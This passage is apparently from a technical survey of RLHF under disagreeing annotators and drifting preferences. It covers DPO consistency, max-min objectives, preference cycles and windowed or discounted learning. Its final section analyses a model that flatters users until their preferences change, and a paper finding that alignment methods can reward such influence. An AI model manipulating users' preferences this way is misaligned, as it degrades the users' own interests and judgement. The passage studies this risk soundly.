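Limiting how far the policy may move from the reference policy can make the loss much larger. Suppose 999 in 1,000 annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 10, and the remaining annotator gives them 0, 10 and 0. If C appears in the data thousands of times as often as A or B, the fitted rewards for A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. A beats C 0.06% of the time and B does so 0.10% of the time because of the one dissenter, so B gets the higher fitted reward. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the limit leaves the trained policy with only A and B, and it produces B, even though A's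 average reward is about 1 and B's is 0.01.

Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with R_max. The construction requires a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the reference policy generates. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the reference policy generates the compared responses, as in the simplest form of RLHF.

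### Recording who gave each label

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. A little information about the annotators helps, such as which labels came from the same person. If one person judged the 70/30 pair twice, independently, A would win both times with probability 37%. If everyone shared the same 51.4% preference for A, the figure would be 26%. The difference shows that annotators disagree and by how much.

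In practice, the two labels from one person can be about different pairs. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such labels jointly, then use it to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate, and crude for wide gaps. In the 70/30 example, A actually wins 51% of the time. Plain DPO's formula, applied to the true average gap, predicts 31%, and the corrected formula predicts 62%.

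A method can be consistent, meaning that it converges to the best policy for the average reward, if it has much more information, such as a label on every pair from an annotator of every type. Among pairs on which all the annotators agree, the log-odds that they chose A equal the sum of the types' reward gaps, because the probabilities of independent choices multiply. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap, so DPO can learn the best policy from the unanimous pairs alone.

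The number of labels needed can be very large. Suppose ten equally common annotator types represent the 70/30 split, with seven favouring A by 1 and three favouring B by 5. If each attempt collects ten labels, one from each type, all ten agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, so one usable comparison takes roughly 100,000 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that fit the policy directly to labels cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree.

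One experiment tested the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary DPO matched the average reward's ordering on 67.4% of test pairs, and the consistent version matched it on 71.7%. But the experiment created its training data by redrawing the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so it doesn't count the labels that a developer would have to discard.

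Training a separate reward model for each group of annotators avoids the waste. The developer averages the models' rewards, relabels the data with the result and runs DPO as usual. If the groups in the 70/30 example are known, about 600 labels are enough to show that B has the higher average reward, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. This figure is rough because measuring the minority's reward gap of 5 depends on labels that go against its preference, and its 180 labels would include only one or two of these.

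### A model for each group

Separate reward models also let a developer give each group its own policy. With ten features, an R_max of 2 and an error of 0.5, the large-sample formula gives 380 labels for one reward model, so four groups need 1,520 labels if the developer recruits equally from each. If annotators arrive at random and one group makes up 5% of them, collecting 380 labels from that group takes 7,600 labels in total.

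When nobody knows the groups in advance, the learner has to infer them. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, estimate each person's weights, pool the data of people whose estimates are close enough, and fit the weights again. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on the policy's shortfall for one person is

sqrt(d) × (1 + gamma × sqrt(N)) / sqrt(lambda)

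Gamma is the threshold for treating two people as similar, N is the number of labels from people whose preferences actually differ, and lambda is the information in the pooled data about the least-covered direction. For example, suppose there are ten features, each person has given 50 labels, and lambda is a tenth of the number of labels:

- With one person's own labels, the bound is 1.41.
- Pooling them with labels from 39 people who have identical preferences reduces it to 0.22.
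- Adding ten people with different preferences, at a gamma of 0.1, raises it to 0.65.

A loose threshold can therefore do more harm than good, although even the mixed pool is better than one person's labels. A strict threshold leaves people in small clusters with too little data. Liu and colleagues also let the learner request new labels about the least-covered directions. If the existing labels cover the directions very unevenly, one new label can be worth up to d of the old ones.

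Sharing features is another way to reduce the number of labels needed from each person. Suppose each person's weights on 4,096 features are a mixture of five patterns common to the whole population. After learning the patterns, the learner has to estimate only five numbers for each new person. With near-tied comparisons and an error of 0.5, that takes about 80 labels, compared with 65,000 for all 4,096 weights. Learning the patterns requires estimating about 20,000 numbers, but everyone's labels contribute. If people differ in ways that the patterns can't represent, more labels won't remove the resulting error. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of shared representations by Park and colleagues, which relies on assumptions about the diversity of preferences and the coverage of the data.

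### Protecting the worst-off group

A max-min objective chooses the policy that maximizes the reward of the group with the lowest reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines this objective with a way to infer the groups, which alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group.

They motivate this with a lower bound on the gap between a single reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and falls with the group's share of the population, but it doesn't depend on the number of labels. They also trained a model with a single reward on film reviews, where a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about conciseness. The model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

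*MPO*, a 2025 paper on combining policies, describes max-min as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights possible, and so relates it to methods in which the developer sets the weights. A max-min learner needs an accurate reward model for every group, so the rarest group can determine how many labels are needed in total.

Max-min also depends on how the groups' reward levels compare, which preference labels can't reveal. In the 70/30 example, if each group's less preferred response has a reward of 0, the max-min policy (ignoring the KL penalty) picks A five times out of six, which gives both groups an average reward of 0.83. Adding 10 to the minority's rewards for both responses changes no win probability, but the majority is then always worse off than the minority, so the policy always picks A. Subtracting 10 instead would make it always pick B.

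Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. Under weak conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that gives the same ranking for every reward consistent with the labels. A developer who wants to use max-min therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's reward or determine it without relying on comparisons.

### Cycles and the game between policies

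Groups that each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle when a developer pools their labels. Suppose three equally large groups have these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A beats B in 59% of pooled labels, B beats C in 59%, and C beats A in 59%. A reward model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

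A general preference model can represent the cycle. Since there may be no best response, the learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and here it picks each of the three responses a third of the time. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to one of the other two responses 59% of the time.

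This approach also handles disagreement well in theory. Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the lowest possible distortion in their table, with or without a limit on KL divergence, and whichever pairs annotators compare. But it doesn't maximise the average reward either. In the 70/30 example, A beats B 51.4% of the time, so the equilibrium is to always pick A.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, bound the cost of learning such preferences from features. In their model, the log-odds that one response beats another are

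(features of the first) × Theta × (features of the second)

Theta is a d × d matrix constrained so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds. We can represent the cycle by placing A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and setting the log-odds to 0.44 times the sine of the angle from one response to the next. This takes two features and a Theta of rank 2. With r independent circles, the rank is at most 2r. Without a limit on the rank, Theta has 45 unknown numbers for ten features and 8.4 million for 4,096.

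Lee and colleagues measure regret by how far the learner's policy falls below a 50% win rate against its strongest opponent, after adjusting for the penalty. They assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. C_min measures coverage of the weakest direction and can't exceed 1/d. They analyse two algorithms:

- Greedy sampling plays the equilibrium policy for the current estimate against the exploration policy in every round. Its regret is at most of order eta × kappa × d⁴ × log²(T)/C_min, or d² × sqrt(kappa × T/C_min) × log(T) if that is smaller.
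- Explore-then-commit draws both responses from the exploration policy for a fixed number of rounds. It then fits a low-rank Theta and keeps the resulting equilibrium policy. Depending on the length of the first phase, its regret is of order kappa × sqrt(eta × r × T)/C_min² or (kappa² × r × T²/C_min⁴)^(1/3), times logarithmic factors.

In the abstract on the conference website, Lee and colleagues call the explore-then-commit regret free of polynomial factors in d, but these factors enter through C_min. Even with the best possible coverage, 1/C_min² equals d². The table shows how many labels are needed for an average shortfall of 0.1 when eta is 10, r is 1 and C_min is 1/d, leaving out kappa, constants and logarithms.

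| Algorithm | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| Explore-then-commit | 1 million | 10 billion |

Explore-then-commit needs fewer labels because it exploits the low rank and stops using labels after the first phase. The number of labels it needs grows in proportion to r, so a more complicated pattern of cycles requires more. Both counts are far above the 10,000 labels that the d²/epsilon² rule gives for a linear reward with ten features, though that rule is for error in reward instead of win rate.

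Lee and colleagues' analysis covers any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. It uses the coverage assumption to avoid the exponential dependence on eta in Wu and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling. Lee and colleagues give that exponential factor as exp(9 × eta), which is about 10^39 when eta is 10.

### Choosing an aggregate

How many labels a method needs is a statistical question, but which aggregate it should aim for is a question of values. In the 70/30 example, without a KL penalty, different aggregates lead to different policies:

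| Aim | Policy | Information needed besides anonymous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda count | Always A | None |
| Equilibrium of the game | Always A | None |
| Highest average reward | Always B | Annotators' groups and a common unit of reward |
| Max-min reward | A five times out of six | Groups, a common unit and a common zero |
| A policy for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | Annotators' and users' groups |

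Developers have good reasons to train a single policy. They often don't know which group a user belongs to, and Shirali and colleagues argue that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual tastes. Pooling everyone's labels also gives the reward model the most data. Pooling loses little when preferences are mild, since the distortion without a KL penalty is at most 1.17 at an R_max of 1. The Borda count's low weight on strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

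They also describe how pooling annotators' feedback can hurt a minority. Suppose a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can vote against its closest rival, B, even when they think B is the better response in a pair.

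The average reward is not a neutral standard either. It gives one unit of log-odds the same importance for everyone, but Whitfill and Slocum's argument about stakes implies that the minority in the 70/30 example might care no more about the outcome than the majority. Shirali and colleagues regard the average as the natural default, but call the choice a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

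A developer has to make this choice before collecting labels. A dataset that doesn't record which labels came from the same person can support the first two aims in the table, but no later analysis can reliably recover the average reward or the groups from it.

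## What happens when preferences change during learning?

Even a dataset that records who gave each label can go out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that new information, social influence and changes in the audience can all shift preferences. If training weights all labels equally, the outdated ones act as errors, and collecting labels over a longer period can make the model worse.

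Old labels can become misleading for several reasons:

- People's tastes change. Readers who liked long answers may come to prefer short ones.
- The annotator pool changes. In the 70/30 example, response A wins 51.4% of the pooled labels. If the minority grows to half of the pool, A wins only 36.9%, although nobody has changed their mind.
- The labelling instructions change. If a developer starts telling annotators to penalise unsupported claims, the labels shift on a date that the developer knows.
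- The model influences people. Users who read an assistant's answers every day may come to like its style.

Responses also change as the policy improves, but the reward function stays the same. The old labels remain accurate, although they may cover the new responses poorly, so discarding them only loses information. This is easy to confuse with preference drift because in both cases a reward model predicts new labels less accurately than old ones. For example, if better responses shrink the typical reward gap between two responses from 2 to 0.5, even a perfect reward model's accuracy falls from 88% to 62%.

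A developer can distinguish a change in annotators' taste from a change in the annotator pool or instructions by having some old pairs labeled again. Using the original annotators and instructions would reveal a change in taste, and changing only the annotators or only the instructions would show how much each matters. Detecting a fall in a win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 labels from each period, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

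### Regret against a moving target

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed choice, so it can hide bad performance when preferences change. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two responses, where everyone prefers A in the first half of the run and B in the second. A learner that always shows A has zero regret against either fixed choice, because always showing B would have been just as bad.

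Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best response under each round's preferences. In the example, showing A in the second half loses 0.5 in win probability each round, so dynamic regret over 100,000 rounds is 25,000.

If preferences can change without limit in every round, no learner can keep dynamic regret low. The theorems therefore depend on a variation budget, P, which is the sum of the distances between the reward weights in successive rounds. If a weight rises from 1 to 2, P is 1, whether the rise is spread steadily over 10,000 labels or happens in a single jump. If the weight then returns to 1, P is 2.

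### How many recent labels to use

Suppose a learner fits d reward weights to its last W labels, and the weights drift by v per label. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, distinguish two sources of error:

- The learning error comes from the randomness of the labels. Without constants and kappa, it is about sqrt(d/W).
- The tracking error arises because older labels describe earlier weights. The oldest label in the window describes weights that may differ from the current ones by v × W.

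Adding them gives

error ≈ sqrt(d/W) + v × W

A longer window reduces the learning error but increases the tracking error. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

best W = (d/(4 × v²))^(1/3)

With 10 features and a drift of 0.0001 per label, the best window is about 630 labels.

| Window | Learning error | Tracking error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
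| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

At the best window, the error is 3 × (d × v/4)^(1/3), or 0.19 here. Running for longer can't lower it, because labels go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. But if tastes drift at a steady rate per week, collecting eight times as many labels per week reduces v to an eighth and halves the error. Without drift, four times as many labels would halve it.

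Including kappa raises this floor. If all comparisons are near-ties, kappa is 4, the best window is 1,000 labels and the error is 0.30. With a kappa of 150, the best window grows to about 3,300 labels and the error rises to 1.0.

### When regret grows as T^(2/3)

If the shortfall in each round is about equal to this error, regret over T rounds is about T times the error, so it grows in proportion to T when the drift per label is constant. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) cites a proof that v^(1/3) × T is the best possible rate for slowly changing bandit problems, so the floor isn't due only to using a window.

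The slower growth in many theorems comes from fixing the total drift instead. If a budget of P is spread evenly over T rounds, v is P/T, and

regret ≈ T × 3 × (d × P/(4 × T))^(1/3) = 3 × (d × P/4)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

| Rounds | Regret with a total drift of 10 | Regret with a drift of 0.0001 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 million | 88,000 | 190,000 |
| 10 million | 410,000 | 1.9 million |

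The first column of regrets describes preferences that change more slowly per label as the run gets longer. The second column is more realistic for a service whose users' tastes keep changing, and there the average shortfall stays at 0.19.

### Windows, discounts and restarts

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, name three main ways to limit the influence of old data:

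- A sliding window gives the last W labels full weight and discards the rest.
- Discounting multiplies a label's weight by a factor gamma, slightly below 1, every time a new label arrives.
- Restarting discards everything at fixed intervals and learns again from nothing.

A discount factor (gamma) of 0.9968 gives about the same precision and average label age as a window of 630 rounds. A label 630 rounds old counts 13% as much as a new one. Wang and colleagues say that practitioners commonly use discounting because preferences often drift gradually. Restarting suits a change in the labelling instructions, since the developer knows when the change happens. Restarting is wasteful for gradual drift, because the learner has almost no data just after each restart.

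Discounting can also save memory. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) uses a one-pass update like Li and colleagues'. Before each update, the algorithm multiplies the accumulated information by gamma, so older evidence counts for less without the learner storing past outcomes.

### Proven rates for drifting logistic bandits

The window calculation assumes that a small drift in the weights causes only a small error in the estimates, but this assumption can fail when comparisons mix features. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 and length is worth 0. Annotators first compare pairs that differ by 1 in accuracy and 0.1 in length, so the reward gap is 1. The value of accuracy then rises to 1.1, and annotators compare pairs that differ by 1 in accuracy alone. The only fixed weights that fit both gaps are 1.1 for accuracy and −1 for length.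 Even with unlimited labels, a drift of 0.1 in the accuracy weight causes an error of 1 in the length weight.

Several early papers on linear bandits claimed regret of order T^(2/3) without ruling out this kind of amplification. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found this gap in the earliest proof and in three later papers. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) acknowledges the same flaw in its own early version. According to Faury and colleagues, a correct analysis of those algorithms gives T^(3/4), unless each action involves only one feature.

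In logistic bandits, drift can also push the estimated weights outside the range that the proof allows, where kappa may be much larger. In the 2021 simulations by Faury and colleagues, the estimate regularly left this range. Their algorithm moves it back in a way that accounts for learning and tracking errors. They prove a rate of T^(2/3) if each action involves one feature, and T^(4/5) otherwise.

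Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits*, improve the general rate to T^(3/4). Lee and Oh match the best bound of this kind with an update that takes less computation. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, reach T^(2/3) for general actions, but only for linear rewards. Their method restarts at regular intervals and treats the drift within each block as error in an otherwise fixed model. The algorithm within each block tolerates this error without needing its size as an input.

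The table assumes 10 features, 100,000 rounds and a total drift of 1, and omits constants and logarithms. Regret can't exceed 100,000.

| Result | Order of the regret bound | Without kappa | With a kappa of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues, one feature per action | kappa × d^(2/3) × P^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| Faury and colleagues, general actions | kappa × d^(9/10) × P^(1/5) × T^(4/5) | 79,000 | 12 million |
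| Lee and Oh, general actions | sqrt(kappa) × d^(3/4) × P^(1/4) × T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 390,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, linear rewards | d × sqrt(T) + d^(5/6) × P^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 18,000 | Not applicable |

With a kappa of 150, none of the logistic bounds is below the trivial limit at this length. Lee and Oh's bound falls below it only after about 23 million rounds, provided the total drift stays at 1.

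These rates also assume that the learner is given the variation budget. When it isn't, Faury and colleagues run copies of their algorithm with different discount factors, and a master algorithm chooses which copy to use for each stretch of rounds. For actions with one feature each, T = 100,000 and weights of length at most 5, their formulas give 57 copies but only 32 stretches, so the master can't run every copy even once.

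### When the best response changes

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) studies pairwise comparisons among K fixed responses without features. As in Saha and Gaillard's method, two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose one response. After every round, each copy redistributes a small share of its total weight to all responses, so a response that used to lose can regain weight quickly if preferences change.

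With K responses and T rounds, regret in win probability is of order sqrt(S × K × T) if preferences change S times. If they drift gradually, it is of order (V × K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the largest changes in any win probability from each round to the next. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. With ten responses, ten changes and 100,000 rounds, the first formula gives about 3,200, while the largest possible regret is 50,000. But the learner has to know S to achieve this. Otherwise the bound grows in proportion to S and is 10,000 in this example.

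Counting every preference change can greatly overstate how hard learning is. In an example from Kleine Buening and Saha, response 1 always beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 55%, but the preference between 2 and 3 reverses every round. Over T rounds, preferences change about T times, although the best response stays the same.

Their algorithm, ANACONDA, has a bound that counts only changes of the best response and doesn't require knowing how many there will be:

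1. It compares random pairs from a set of responses that still look good.
2. It removes a response once the labels show that it has lost too much over some stretch of rounds.
3. At random times, it brings removed responses back for a trial, in case one of them has become the best.
4. When no good responses remain, it starts again with all of them.

The regret is at most of order K × sqrt((changes + 1) × T) × log³(T). In the previous example, this is about 10,000 without the log³(T) factor, but that factor is about 1,500, so the full bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires one response to beat all the others in every round, which excludes the cycles that can arise when annotators disagree.

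Neither method generalises from one prompt to another. Saha and Gupta leave problems with contexts to future work.

### Discounting old labels in DPO

Son and colleagues apply discounting to direct preference optimisation with a fixed dataset. Their method, NS-DPO, requires a date for each label and multiplies the label's DPO loss by gamma^(age). At a gamma of 0.95, a label from 14 time steps ago counts about half as much as a new one, and one from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much. The method is designed to find a policy that suits preferences at the end of the data, so the guarantee concerns the final shortfall instead of dynamic regret.

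For policies with linear features and good coverage, the shortfall is of order

d × sqrt(P) / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels. The theorem assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on P and has labels from every time step. With 10 features, a total drift of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 100 million labels, and halving the error takes 16 times as many. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, P grows in proportion to n and the bound gets larger as labels accumulate. The window calculation gives a constant error in that case, so the theorem may be pessimistic.

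Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with three datasets in which they created the drift themselves:

- They moved answers to survey questions gradually from US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- They labelled UltraFeedback pairs with one reward model up to a certain date and with another afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage was largest when nearly all the labels reversed late in the data, and the two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer reversed.
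- They changed the labels on Anthropic's dialogues from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO was over 10 percentage points more accurate.

Adding the date to the prompt, so the model could learn the change itself, barely helped ordinary DPO. NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on data without drift, which suggests that mild discounting is fairly safe when labels are plentiful.

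These tests favour discounting in other ways. For sudden preference changes in Anthropic's dialogues, Son and colleagues set gamma using the date of the change, which a developer may not know. In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window needed more training steps to reach accuracy similar to that of NS-DPO. The language-model experiments don't include that comparison, so they don't show whether discounting beats training only on recent labels.

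The experiments also can't show how fast real preferences drift. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 measurement of drift in real preference data, though one may exist. Without an estimate of v, a developer can't tell whether the best window is 600 labels or 600,000.

### When the model changes what people want

Lee and Oh, like Hu and colleagues, assume that the way the reward weights change over time doesn't depend on the learner's choices. This is reasonable for seasonal changes in taste, but not if the model's own answers influence its users' preferences.

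Suppose a user initially gives plain answers a reward of 2 and flattering ones a reward of 0. After a month of flattery, the reward for flattering answers rises to 5, while plain ones stay at 2. The flattery was worthwhile according to the later preferences, but it made every answer worse according to the initial ones. Dynamic regret does not reflect this conflict once the change is complete, because the model then gives the user's preferred response in every round.

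*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models preference change with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world. The reward for an action can then depend on which version of the person evaluates it. The paper shows that existing alignment methods can give the AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

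Using only the initial preferences would remove the incentive in this example, but it would also ignore changes people have good reasons to make, such as wanting more technical answers after learning about a subject. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each one either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.
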